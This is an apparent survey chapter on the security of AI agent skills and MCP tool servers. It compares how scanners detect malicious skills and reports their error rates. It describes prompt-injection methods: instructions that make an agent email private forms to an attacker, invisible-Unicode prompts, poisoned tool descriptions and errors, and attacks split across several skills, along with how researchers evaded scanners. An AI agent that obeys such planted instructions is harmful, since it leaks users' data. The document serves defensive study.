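A few tools partly make up for this. Koi offers Clawdex, a skill that checks a user's installed skills against its database of malicious ones. It helps only people who install it, and they need to get the real one, because Koi has also found malicious skills disguised as security scanners. VT-sentinel, a community plugin for OpenClaw that VirusTotal described in April, can quarantine files already known to be harmful. By default it looks up SKILL.md files only by their hash, so changing one character would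 avoid a match.

Runtimes could regularly download a signed list of withdrawn skills and refuse to load them. Checking the list on the user's computer would avoid revealing to the registry which skills that person has. Runtime developers would need to agree on who maintains the list and how authors could appeal, since a mistake would disable a skill for everyone. The list would also have to cover modified copies, for example by blocking a publisher's signing key as well as individual hashes.

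Even automatic removal couldn't undo what a skill had already done. In February VirusTotal described evilweather, a ClawHub skill whose example command showed the weather and also added the attacker's key to the computer's list of keys accepted for login. If the command succeeded on a machine that accepts remote logins, the attacker could still log in after the user deleted the skill.

Attackers also keep any passwords they have already stolen. Zenity Labs advises anyone who can't rule out that the July malware ran to replace every password and key it could have reached. For TrojanPony, AIR advises erasing the computer, reinstalling the operating system, and changing the passwords from a different, clean computer.

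## What reviewers and scanners detect and what they miss

Removing a malicious skill from a registry doesn't help people who have already installed it, so registries and companies also try to catch bad skills before they are installed. A scanner is a program that inspects a skill folder and labels it safe or risky. Most scanners use one or more of three methods: pattern rules, analysis of code and data flow, and a language model that acts as a judge.

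To compare them, suppose an attacker publishes two altered copies of pdf-processing. In the upload copy, fill_form.py sends every completed form to the attacker's server. In the email copy, the script is clean, but a sentence in FORMS.md tells the agent to email each form to an "archive service" that the attacker runs.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes text that often appears in malicious software, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. The scanner works in four steps:

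1. It lists the files in the folder and opens the types it can read.
2. It compares their text with every rule.
3. It gives each match a severity.
4. It combines the severities into a label.

The scanner would probably flag the line of fill_form.py that contacts the server in the upload copy. It would probably flag nothing in the email copy, because the new sentence contains no command or code.

Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector can run without a language model. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanners' rules look for suspicious commands, handling of passwords and keys, typical prompt-injection phrases and risky installation steps. In this mode, each scanner took less than a second per skill. But the rules don't consider a skill's purpose, so they treat a network connection the same way in a PDF skill as in one for publishing websites.

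### Analysis of code and data flow

Data-flow analysis follows a piece of information through a program. For fill_form.py, the scanner marks the contents of the form as private, follows them from one variable to the next, and checks where they end up. The original script writes them to a new PDF, while the upload copy passes them to a function that sends data to the internet. For the upload copy, the scanner can return the whole path from the line that reads the form to the line that sends its contents.

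Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, combined this with four other checks, each scored from 0 to 100:

S = 0.15s₁ + 0.20s₂ + 0.30s₃ + 0.15s₄ + 0.10s₅ + bonus

Here s₁ measures dangerous keywords, s₂ statistical signs of encoded content, s₃ data flow, s₄ unusual combinations of code libraries, and s₅ differences between the skill's description and its code. The bonus adds 5 or 10 points when several checks find something. The scanner flags a skill that scores 25 or more. A complete data-flow chain adds 30 points, which is enough to flag a skill by itself, while keywords can add at most 15.

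Chen and colleagues tested the scanner on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones covering 16 types of attack. They made most of the malicious samples by adding attacks to real skills. The scanner caught 62.4% of them and wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless skills. The results varied greatly by type:

| Attack type | Samples | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 28 | 92.9 |
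| Code concealed inside other data | 28 | 92.9 |
| Encoded commands | 29 | 44.8 |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 41.7 |
| Running a script from the internet | 29 | 27.6 |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0.0 |

The scanner missed all 11 file-destroying attacks because they used the same commands as legitimate clean-up scripts. It caught some prompt injections only because they included blocks of code. Several groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

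### Joining the instructions to the code

An attack can also be split between SKILL.md and a script, as in Schmotz and colleagues' backup demonstration. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar PowerPoint skill. Its backup instruction looks routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so neither part looks suspicious alone. The upload address contains the name SkillJect, so the skill may well come from attack research rather than from a criminal.

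Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called SCS that translates instructions into simple program statements. For the email copy of pdf-processing, a simplified translation might be:

```
form = read_file("completed-form.pdf")
send_email("archive service", form)
```

SCS then combines these statements with the analysis of the scripts. It records where each value came from, how sensitive it is and what it could be used to do, then applies fixed rules to those records. It could therefore report that a private form reaches an outside address, even though no script sends it.

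The translation can contain mistakes because a language model does it. Zhao and colleagues checked 400 instruction steps from real skills, and five models each translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of them correctly.

### A language model as judge

A language model can read the whole skill and judge whether its actions fit its purpose. Ou and colleagues' scanner, SkillLite, divides the work:

1. Ordinary programs collect evidence from every file, such as network connections, hidden content and attempts to skip the user's approval.
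2. A language model reads SKILL.md and lists what the skill should need to do. For pdf-processing, that would include reading and writing PDFs but not contacting a server.
3. The scanner puts each piece of evidence next to the surrounding text and the list of expected actions.
4. The model decides whether the skill is malicious and gives its reasons.

Both preparatory steps matter, at least for the small model that Ou and colleagues used. On one test set, SkillLite missed 3.9% of malicious skills with both steps, 67.4% without the collected evidence, and 70.8% without the list of expected actions.

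Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* explains that ClawHub checks skills with two language models. VirusTotal first checks the files for known malware. Its Code Insight tool, built on Gemini 3 Flash, then reads SKILL.md and the scripts that file refers to. VirusTotal designed the tool to summarise what a skill does rather than what its author claims. ClawHub's own scanner passes the skill to another model, GPT-5.5 by default. ClawHub rejects skills it considers malicious.

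Cisco's scanner can combine all three methods. A final model removes duplicate findings and those it classifies as false alarms. A company can change the policy that determines which skills count as safe.

The table shows what each method would probably return for the two altered copies.

| Method | Upload copy | Email copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | A suspicious line in the script | Nothing |
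| Data flow in code | The path from the form to the server | Nothing |
| Joint analysis of text and code | The path from the form to the server | The path from the form to the email |
| Language model as judge | A warning that PDF forms don't require an upload | A warning, unless the model accepts the "archive service" as genuine |

### Error rates on test sets

Scanners can miss a malicious skill or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Ou and colleagues measured both kinds of error on several test sets. One, MalSkillBench, has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. A smaller set has 299 harmless skills and the 157 public-registry skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious.

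| Scanner | MalSkillBench: missed (%) | MalSkillBench: false alarms (%) | Registry skills: missed (%) | Registry skills: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, no language model | 74.3 | 12.0 | 92.8 | 4.4 |
| Cisco, with language model | 9.3 | 46.0 | 18.5 | 26.4 |
| SkillSpector, no language model | 52.2 | 20.7 | 84.1 | 13.7 |
| SkillSpector, with language model | 36.2 | 27.2 | 79.1 | 20.7 |
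| SkillWard | 39.3 | 0.8 | 92.9 | 0.3 |
| SkillLite | 13.2 | 5.1 | 26.3 | 4.8 |

Without a language model, Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector missed most of the real malicious skills. With a model, Cisco's scanner caught far more of them but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless skills. SkillLite had a better balance between detection and false alarms, though it still missed about one real malicious skill in four.

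Ou and colleagues wanted scanners that run on modest computers, so they used small language models throughout. The table may therefore understate what Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector can do with better models.

Zhao and colleagues tested scanners with larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. The next table shows each scanner's average results across five models, except for SkillFortify, which uses fixed rules without a language model. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

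| Scanner | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SCS | 5 | 24 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 16 | 18 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 10 | 53 |
| SkillSpector | 12 | 51 |
| SkillFortify | 9 | 68 |

SkillFortify caught 107 of the 117 malicious skills but also flagged 80 of the 117 harmless ones. It missed the PowerPoint skill because its rules could not connect the instruction to the script. Larger models clearly helped SkillSpector find malicious skills but didn't solve the problem of false alarms.

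### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a scanner with low error rates can produce mostly false alerts, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, which is close to the lowest measured rate, and that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag 152 malicious skills and 4,992 harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
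|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 152 | 4,992 | 5,144 |
| Passed | 8 | 94,848 | 94,856 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

Only 152 of the 5,144 alerts, or about 3%, are correct. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take a person more than 850 hours. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.15%.

SkillWard's false-alarm rate in the registry test is close to that, but it caught only 7.1% of the malicious skills. At those rates it would flag about 11 malicious skills and 300 harmless ones, so fewer than 4% of its alerts would be correct.

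The same table also supports using scanners, since the share of malicious skills falls from one in 625 before the scan to about one in 12,000 among those that pass. This holds only if the scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills people encounter, including skills whose authors tested them against the scanner.

Zhao and colleagues scanned 66,157 ClawHub skills with SCS, which flagged 2,473. They ran the flagged skills in a test environment, reviewed them by hand, and confirmed 627 as malicious. About 25% of the alerts were therefore right, much better than 3%. But two publishers accounted for 88% of the confirmed skills, so the scanner was often finding the same campaign again. Nobody reviewed the 63,684 skills it passed, so the scan doesn't show how many malicious ones it missed.

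SCS wrongly flagged less than 3% of the skills in that scan, compared with 24% of the harmless skills in the smaller test. A false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on which harmless skills are in the sample. Chen and colleagues scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills, and the highest scores went mainly to legitimate security tools, which contain many of the same commands as malware.

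### The Trail of Bits tests

These error rates describe attacks that didn't change in response to the scanner. In June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported that its researchers had designed four openly harmful skills to get past particular scanners, and got at least one past each of the scanners used by ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh. Three of the skills took less than an hour in total to devise and build, and the fourth took a few hours.

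The scanners failed for three main reasons:

- ClawHub's own scanner cut off a long file before reaching the harmful part. The model behind VirusTotal's scanner also missed it, apparently because the file's layout confused it.
- Cisco's scanner and those on skills.sh didn't properly examine some types of file. A harmless script could therefore hide the fact that the skill also contained harmful code in another form.
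- The language models accepted a plausible business reason for a dangerous change to the computer's settings.

In the third case, Cisco's scanner with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did flag the suspicious web address. It warned that someone might take over the address later, but didn't mention that the skill's author might already control it. The scanner gave the skill three low-severity findings and labelled it safe.

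The first two failures look fixable. A scanner can reject any skill it can't read in full, and ClawHub already accepts only certain file types. Trail of Bits proposed a stricter mode for Cisco's scanner that rejects files it can't examine, and better support for two more programming languages. Neither change helps with a false business reason in an otherwise valid skill, because the scanner would need access to the company's real settings to check it.

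The tests show that evading a scanner takes little work. A publisher can run a public scanner privately, revise the skill after each alert and publish only the version that passes. The tests don't give a general failure rate, because the researchers chose attacks that would succeed.

### An honest skill that looks dangerous

Trail of Bits also found the opposite problem in Anthropic's official skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Each includes a script that makes LibreOffice, a free office program, work in restricted environments. The script forces LibreOffice to load extra code that changes how it communicates with other programs. Malware often uses the same technique.

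One of Cisco's pattern rules rated this a medium risk. Cisco's language model rated it low, apparently because of the explanation in the script. That explanation is probably true, but a malicious skill could include the same words. A scanner that ignored such explanations would flag Anthropic's skills, but relying on them would make it easier to evade.

The helper could also cause harm unintentionally. Trail of Bits warns that an attacker who could put a file in the right temporary folder could get the script to load it. "Honest" and "safe" are therefore separate judgements, and a single label can't express both.

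### Instructions that people can't see

In October 2026 VirusTotal drew attention to malicious skills that hide instructions from reviewers. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* showed one way to do this by adding an instruction in invisible Unicode characters to a real skill from OpenAI. Some models, including versions of Gemini, Claude and Grok, can read these characters as ordinary words.

Pattern rules are very good at finding text written in invisible characters. Every character has a number, so a program can list the invisible ones without understanding the message. Some emoji and writing systems use invisible characters legitimately, but a long run of them in an English guide to PDF forms would be hard to justify.

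Hidden HTML comments are even easier to find because they are visible in the raw file. Reviewers should read the raw text and run a check for invisible characters.

### Harm from several skills together

A scanner that examines skills one at a time can miss harm that arises only when two are used together. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) gives the example of a backup skill that leaves passwords in a shared folder and a debugging skill that publishes the folder's contents. Both have a legitimate purpose, but a hostile web page could get an agent to run one after the other and publish the passwords.

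*Runaway Reaction* (2026) expresses the problem with sets. G(s) contains everything a skill s can do, alone or by combining its own abilities, and Q contains everything that is safe. Two skills used together can do everything in:

G(s₁) ∪ G(s₂) ∪ E

Scanning each skill separately can show that each is safe by itself, but it doesn't check the actions that need both skills. For example, an agent with a pdf-processing skill and a skill that sends email could email the contents of a contract. If a combination is safe, each skill in it must be safe, but skills that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

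Checking every combination of skills quickly becomes impractical. A user with 40 skills has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Simple rules would also flag too many combinations. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examined 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills and found that 22.25% matched a forbidden combination, most often access to both private files and the network. Many of these pairs would never cause harm, and pdf-processing would match the same pattern when paired with almost any email skill.

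*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a tool called KnotScryer connects two skills only if the agent can see the first one's output and pass it to the second. KnotScryer found 612 dangerous chains among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. The researchers then planted hostile text in material that the first skill in a chain would read. Across nine combinations of agent and model, with up to two attempts each, the attack worked in 79.2% of cases.

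In one example, a user asked an agent to check their email and handle whatever was needed. A hostile message asked for information about an audit, and the agent used a second skill to send confidential contract amounts to the attacker. The message named that second skill, so the attacker had to know the user had installed it.

Cisco's scanner rated every skill safe in 84 of the 612 chains (13.7%). It flagged at least one skill in 522 others, so scanning skills separately would have given some warning, though not about the combination. Li, Fu and colleagues suggest advising users not to install such skills together, or hiding one of them from the agent during a task.

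*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found harm in at most 1.4% of runs on average when one skill ran alone, but in about 34% to 36% when two ran together. The rate for pairs exceeded 90% with DeepSeek-V4 and was lower with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the choice of model still affects the risk.

An attacker who controls several skills can also divide an attack among them. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, used AI agents to build 213 such cases from real ClawHub skills. In one case, three skills for reviewing prescriptions each make a small change with a plausible medical reason, and together the changes remove a warning about a severe drug interaction.

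The attacks succeeded in 89.4% of runs on average across Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw with eight models. That rate doesn't predict how often a new attack would work, because the researchers kept only cases that had already passed a scanner and caused the intended harm. The attacker must get several skills onto the same computer, though publishing them as one package would make that easier.

Zhu and colleagues then tried other scanners. When these examined one skill at a time, they approved 86.6% to 94.3% of the altered skills, only slightly below the rate for the originals. Examining all the skills in a case together lowered approval rates only to between 81.7% and 83.0%. A prototype worked better by asking a model to describe what each skill does, connect the steps and imagine the result. It lowered the approval rate by more than 30 percentage points for attacks in which each skill built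 on the previous one, but by less for other attacks.

### How far to rely on a scan

Trail of Bits concludes that "no amount of scanning or LLM analysis can reliably detect malicious content" in skills. For agents that do sensitive work, it advises organisations to avoid public marketplaces and use collections they have reviewed themselves. It also notes that Anthropic lets organisations manage plugins centrally for Claude Cowork and web users. Central management controls which plugins employees can get, but someone still has to review the plugins.

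The conclusion is right about skills from a determined attacker, but many attackers put in little effort. The ClawHavoc campaign reused the same tricks in hundreds of skills, and scanners are good at detecting such repetition. Different methods also catch different attacks. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 run 150 malicious samples in an isolated environment. Claude recognised 84.2% of attacks that ran a ready-made program, while their scanner caught 42.1%. For code hidden in other data, Claude recognised 55.6% and the scanner caught 92.9%.

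Chen and colleagues propose running cheap checks on every skill, sending the roughly 2% with unclear results to a language model, and using a sandbox to limit the harm from anything both miss. They estimate that this would cost about a fiftieth as much as having a model read every skill. However, skills that pass the cheap checks never reach the model, and in their own test these would include every attack that destroyed files.

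Scanners are therefore more useful for rejecting skills than for approving them. A company could automatically reject skills with known malware, invisible instructions or files the scanner can't read, and have a person examine other alerts. For skills that pass, it would still need to check the publisher, pin the version and run the scripts in a sandbox. It should also scan again after every update, although rescanning would not have caught the changed web page in AIR's experiment.

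## Skills and tool servers compared as ways to distribute code

A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions to call, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Skills and tool servers could do many of the same jobs, such as filling in PDF forms. A scanner can open a skill's files, but it may have no files to open for a tool server, because the server's code can run on someone else's computer.

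### How an MCP server works

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025. Li and colleagues explain that connecting M applications to N tools used to require up to M × N separate integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool only has to support the protocol, so the total falls to M + N. For 10 applications and 20 tools, that is 30 implementations instead of up to 200 integrations.

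The runtime first requests a list of the server's tools. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, each definition includes a name, a description in plain language and an input schema, which sets out the arguments and their types. A definition for the PDF function might be:

```
{
  "name": "fill_form",
  "description": "Fills in a PDF form and saves a completed copy.",
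  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "form":   { "type": "string", "description": "Path of the blank form" },
      "values": { "type": "object", "description": "Field names and contents" }
    },
    "required": ["form", "values"]
  }
}
```

The model chooses a tool by reading its name and description, much as it chooses a skill. It then writes the arguments, and the runtime sends them to the server. Without a few routine fields, the request looks like this:

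```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "fill_form",
    "arguments": {
      "form": "tax-form.pdf",
      "values": { "surname": "Lopez", "account": "12345678" }
    }
  }
}
```

The server fills in the form and returns a result:

```
{
  "result": {
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Saved tax-form-completed.pdf" }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, so `fill_form` should reject a call that omits the form or gives a number instead of a path. A server can also publish a schema for its results, and the runtime can check the results against it.

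A local server is a program on the user's computer, and the runtime usually starts it. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the runtime reaches it over the internet. The model receives the same kind of definition and result in both cases.

### The PDF function delivered three ways

Suppose a developer offers the form-filling function as the pdf-processing skill, as a local server and as a remote server.

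| | Skill | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | Where the runtime runs commands, often the user's computer | The user's computer | The operator's machines |
| Who can read the code | The user and the agent | The user, if it comes as source code | The operator, unless it publishes the code |
| What enters the context | Description, instructions, script output | Tool definition, arguments, result | Tool definition, arguments, result |
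| Where credentials are | The user's computer | The user's computer | The operator's machines, with a login token on the user's side |
| Who can change it | The author through updates, and anyone who can edit the folder | The author through updates, and anyone who can edit the program | The operator, at any time |
| How to withdraw it | Each user deletes the folder | Each user removes the program and its settings | The operator shuts it down, or an organisation cuts off access |

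A practical problem with the remote version is that the blank form is on the user's computer. According to Model Context Protocol's *File Uploads Charter*, servers that need a file currently ask in prose for a local path or for the file in base64, which encodes any file as text. Base64 makes a file about a third larger, according to Box's *Upload and download binary with MCP*, so a 75 KB form becomes roughly 100 KB of text and takes up a lot of the context window.

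On 10 November 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog described a draft extension that would let a user send a file to a server without the model having to read it. In the blog's example, a user approves the transfer of a PDF, and the runtime sends the server only the file's details, then uploads the contents directly to storage. The extension was still experimental and had no reference implementation. Even if it works well, the server's operator would still receive a user's tax form, whereas a well-behaved skill or local server can leave the form on the user's computer.

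A skill that fills in a tax form may need credentials, such as a password, to submit it. Red Hat notes that the skill specification doesn't prescribe how to manage credentials, and warns against ever putting them in the skill itself. The skill's script would probably read them from the user's computer, where other scripts may be able to read them too. A remote server can keep the tax office credentials on its operator's machines, out of reach of the model and the user's other skills. The runtime then needs only a token for the server. The Model Context Protocol security guide forbids servers to accept tokens that weren't issued for them, which limits what someone can do with a stolen token.

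In return, the user has to trust the operator much more. A dishonest operator could submit forms the user never approved, and a break-in could expose every customer's key.

Skills are the easiest of the three to inspect and preserve. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) describes them as ordinary files that people can version with Git, keep in Google Drive and share with a team. A user can pin a reviewed copy of pdf-processing, and if its packages are already on the computer, fill_form.py can run offline and will keep working if the author disappears. A local server distributed as source code has most of these advantages, but a remote server stops working when its operator stops paying for it.

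A user can hash a remote server's tool definitions, but not the code behind them. The specification lets a server change its list of tools and recommends that it notify runtimes that have subscribed to such changes. If the operator of `fill_form` began keeping a copy of every form, the tool's definition would stay the same, so the change would not trigger a notification. Similarly, in AIR's experiment, the skill stayed the same while the web page behind it changed.

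Central control is still valuable when the operator is honest. The operator can fix a flaw for everyone at once or shut down a dangerous function, while a withdrawn skill remains on every computer that has a copy. An organisation can also block a tool without the operator's help. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, requests to remote servers now include the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block `fill_form` without reading the rest of the message. These measures can't recover forms that users have already sent.

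### Local servers share the risks of scripts

Turning fill_form.py into a local server changes how the model calls it, but not what the code can do. The security guide warns that an attacker with a malicious local server could run any command with the runtime's privileges. Anthropic's specification of November 2025 similarly warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution." The schema limits the request to a path and some values, but while handling it, the server could still read saved passwords or change the bank account number, then return the usual message.

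Installing a local server can be dangerous even if the agent never uses it, because an attacker may have put a harmful command in its startup settings. A Model Context Protocol proposal warned that one-click installation could run such commands without showing them to the user. The protocol's security guide now requires runtimes that offer one-click installation to show the whole command and get approval first, but it only recommends running the server in a sandbox. Users who read the command may still learn little about what the program does if the command just starts something called pdf-server.

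In Claude Code, a local server may be less protected than a script. The built-in sandbox covers shell commands, so it applies to fill_form.py when the agent runs it, but presumably not to a server that the runtime starts. A server can also keep running between calls, and the guide warns that an attacker may be able to reach a poorly secured server through the user's browser.

### What typed definitions can and can't prevent

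A typed call to a tool server gives the user more to check than a skill's request to run a script. The specification recommends that runtimes show the arguments before sending them, so a user might notice, for example, that a field meant for a surname contains the text of a contract.

Typed tools also limit what a hostile instruction can make an agent do, if the agent has no other way to act. An agent that can only call `fill_form` can fill in a form wrongly, but it can't install a program unless the server provides a way to do so. Most of this protection disappears when the agent also has a shell. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak data, wherever its tools came from. Claude Code has a shell by default, so adding a typed server doesn't restrict what it can do.

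Tool descriptions can also carry an injection. The description of `fill_form` could include an instruction for the model to put text from the user's other documents in its call so that the server can "validate" the form. The model would read this instruction before making any call, and the extra text would satisfy the schema because `values` accepts any fields. A stricter schema with named fields and maximum lengths would leave much less room for stolen text, but a dishonest author has no reason to write one.

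Other parts of MCP carry prose too. Servers can supply general instructions, which the MCP blog compares to a user manual for the model. Results and error messages can contain any text, and the specification recommends passing error messages to the model so that it can correct a failed call. A hostile server could return an error saying that a form needs a copy of the user's passport, and the model might try again with the copy attached.

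A server that isn't malicious can still pass an attacker's instructions to an agent. The maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event, and an MCP calendar server returned the event to the agent. The attack was dangerous because the agent also had a legitimate tool for running code on the computer.

MCP tool definitions can include annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour. For example, `readOnlyHint` indicates that a tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` that it may delete or overwrite something. If the author omits them, a runtime should assume that the tool can make destructive changes and contact outside systems. These defaults are safer than those a skill's header provides, but the maintainers acknowledge that a server can supply false hints. They require runtimes to distrust annotations from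 untrusted servers, and advise using network controls or a sandbox when a limit must be enforced.

In March 2026 the maintainers reported that no MCP runtime showed annotations in its approval prompts. They called GitHub's read-only mode the closest working example, and about 17% of users had turned it on.

### Comparing ChatGPT plugins, MCP and skills

Li and colleagues compare skills and MCP with ChatGPT plugins, which had the strictest controls of the three. A plugin's author listed its operations in OpenAPI, a standard format for describing web services, and the user enabled the plugin for one conversation at a time. Calling a plugin was much like calling a remote MCP server today. After OpenAI shut down plugins, it directed developers to custom GPTs and later to connectors based on MCP.

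The comparison covers nine properties and rates eight of them for security on four levels:

- **Mitigated:** the design prevents the exposure.
- **Partially exposed:** there is a limit, but it depends on the runtime behaving correctly.
- **Exposed:** nothing enforces a limit, so safety depends on convention or the user's care.
- **Critically exposed:** nothing enforces a limit, and the design makes the exposure worse, for example by hiding it.

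The ninth property, the expertise needed to publish, has its own scale. In the table, "partial" means partially exposed and "critical" means critically exposed.

| Property | Decided by | ChatGPT plugins | MCP | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of instructions | Specification | Mitigated | Partial | Exposed |
| Separation of data and instructions | Specification | Mitigated | Partial | Critical |
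| Declaration of capabilities | Specification | Mitigated | Partial | Exposed |
| Trust granted by an approval | Specification | Mitigated | Exposed | Critical |
| Where code runs | Runtime | Mitigated | Partial to exposed | Partial to exposed |
| Isolation | Runtime | Mitigated | Partial to exposed | Partial to critical |
| Resources within reach | Runtime | Mitigated | Partial to exposed | Partial to critical |
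| Review before publication | Distribution | Mitigated | Exposed | Exposed |
| Expertise needed to publish | Distribution | High | Medium | Low |

The second column shows who could fix each weakness. A runtime maker can already sandbox every script, but only the standard's maintainers can require every skill to declare the files it needs. Li and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected because, even if a runtime isolates a skill, nobody can tell whether the isolation is tight enough when the skill never had to state its needs. This is their best argument, and the declaration row supports it. `fill_form` at least declares an operation and its arguments, while a skill has to provide only a name and a description.

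The argument is weaker for local servers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an MCP declaration doesn't cover the files and network addresses the server itself uses. A reviewer choosing a sandbox for a local version of `fill_form` would therefore have much the same difficulty as with the script.

Their extra penalty for skills under isolation is also hard to justify. They give it because a bundled script's code stays out of the context window, but so does a local server's. If anything, the skill should do better here, since the agent can read fill_form.py.

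The "critical" rating for trust depends on three claims about skills. The first two, that an approval lasts across sessions and that it survives changes to the content, can also be true of an approved MCP server. The third is that the specification gives skills the authority of the system prompt, but the published text doesn't assign them a level of authority. MCP may deserve a slightly better rating than "exposed", because its current specification says there "SHOULD" always be a person able to refuse a tool call. This is strongly recommended but not required, so a runtime can omit it.

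The perfect rating for plugins also looks too generous. Li and colleagues mark MCP down because the model reads prose tool descriptions, but OpenAPI also has free-text description fields. A plugin's response couldn't add operations, but it could presumably influence which available operation the model used next. The "exposed" rating for skill reviews also needs qualifying, because ClawHub now scans every upload, although the scan can miss a malicious skill.

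The table also leaves out the properties on which skills do best: whether users can read the code, pin its version, and use it without sending their data to anyone. With those rows, remote servers would look considerably worse, as would plugins, which also ran on their providers' machines.

Li and colleagues based the ratings on specifications and vendor documentation, so the ratings don't measure how often attacks succeed. A direct experiment would put the same hostile sentence in SKILL.md and in a tool description, and test both with the same model and runtime. Researchers have measured attack success rates for skills and for tool results, but on different tasks and models, so those rates can't be compared directly.

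The comparison is good evidence that plugins gave third-party authors less power than skills do, but much weaker evidence that a local MCP server is safer than a skill with a script.

### Combining skills, servers and hooks

Many installations use both forms. Anthropic recommends using MCP to connect to an outside service and a skill to explain how to use that service well. For example, a server might give the agent access to a company's database, while a skill describes the tables and the queries that work.

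This combination can let a skill's author use credentials without seeing them. Keeping a password on a remote server protects it from theft, but a malicious skill can still misuse it through the agent. Suppose the user has connected a trustworthy email server and then installs the copy of pdf-processing that tells the agent to email each form to an attacker. The server receives a valid request from a logged-in user, so its operator has no obvious reason to reject it.

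A plugin can bundle skills, hooks, MCP servers and subagents (separate agents that handle part of the work). A PDF plugin might contain a guide to forms, a local server that fills them in and a hook that checks the finished file. This is convenient, but a reviewer has to read the guide, inspect the server's code and see what the hook runs. If the plugin connects to a remote server, pinning the plugin's version doesn't pin the server's code.

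Hooks can also protect against the rest of a bundle. Anthropic advises putting firm rules in hooks, because an instruction in a skill is only "a request, not a guarantee". A company could write a hook that blocks emails to outside addresses, whichever skill suggested them. The company should install that hook itself rather than rely on one from the plugin that the hook is meant to restrict.

The boundary between skills and tool servers is becoming less clear. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a proposal, SEP-2640, for MCP servers to deliver skills along with their tools, as resources, MCP's term for content that an agent can read. Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents, reported that the proposal had not yet been merged into the protocol. Microsoft (2026) already offers something similar in its .NET toolkit. A central team publishes a skill on a server, and every agent in the organisation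 can use it without anyone having to update each agent.

Serving a company's own skills from a server could solve much of the withdrawal problem, because agents no longer depend on scattered copies. With a stranger's server, the user loses one of the main advantages of skills, because the operator could change the instructions between tasks and the user might have no earlier copy to compare them with. Tying each approval to a hash would be especially useful here.

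### Which form to use

A skill is the natural choice for knowledge and procedures, such as how a company formats its reports or checks an invoice. If it contains no scripts, the reviewer has only text to read, though the text can still misdirect the agent. Skills also work well for processing private files that don't need to leave the computer. For example, running a reviewed copy of pdf-processing with locked packages in a sandbox without network access is a better way to fill in a tax form than sending the form to an unfamiliar operator.

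A local server makes more sense when the agent needs a few well-defined functions and has no shell. It can also suit a program that has to keep a connection open, such as one that controls a browser. Anyone installing a local server should review and isolate it as carefully as a script, because a typed interface doesn't guarantee what the code behind it does.

Remote servers are best for functions that already depend on someone else's system. If the tax office ran a server for submitting forms, using it would expose little that the office wouldn't receive anyway, and the office could fix or withdraw the function for everyone. A company can get similar benefits by running a server for its own database, with separate permissions for each employee. A server for filling in PDFs run by an unknown company offers much less benefit, and the user has to send that company a copy of their tax form to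 use it.
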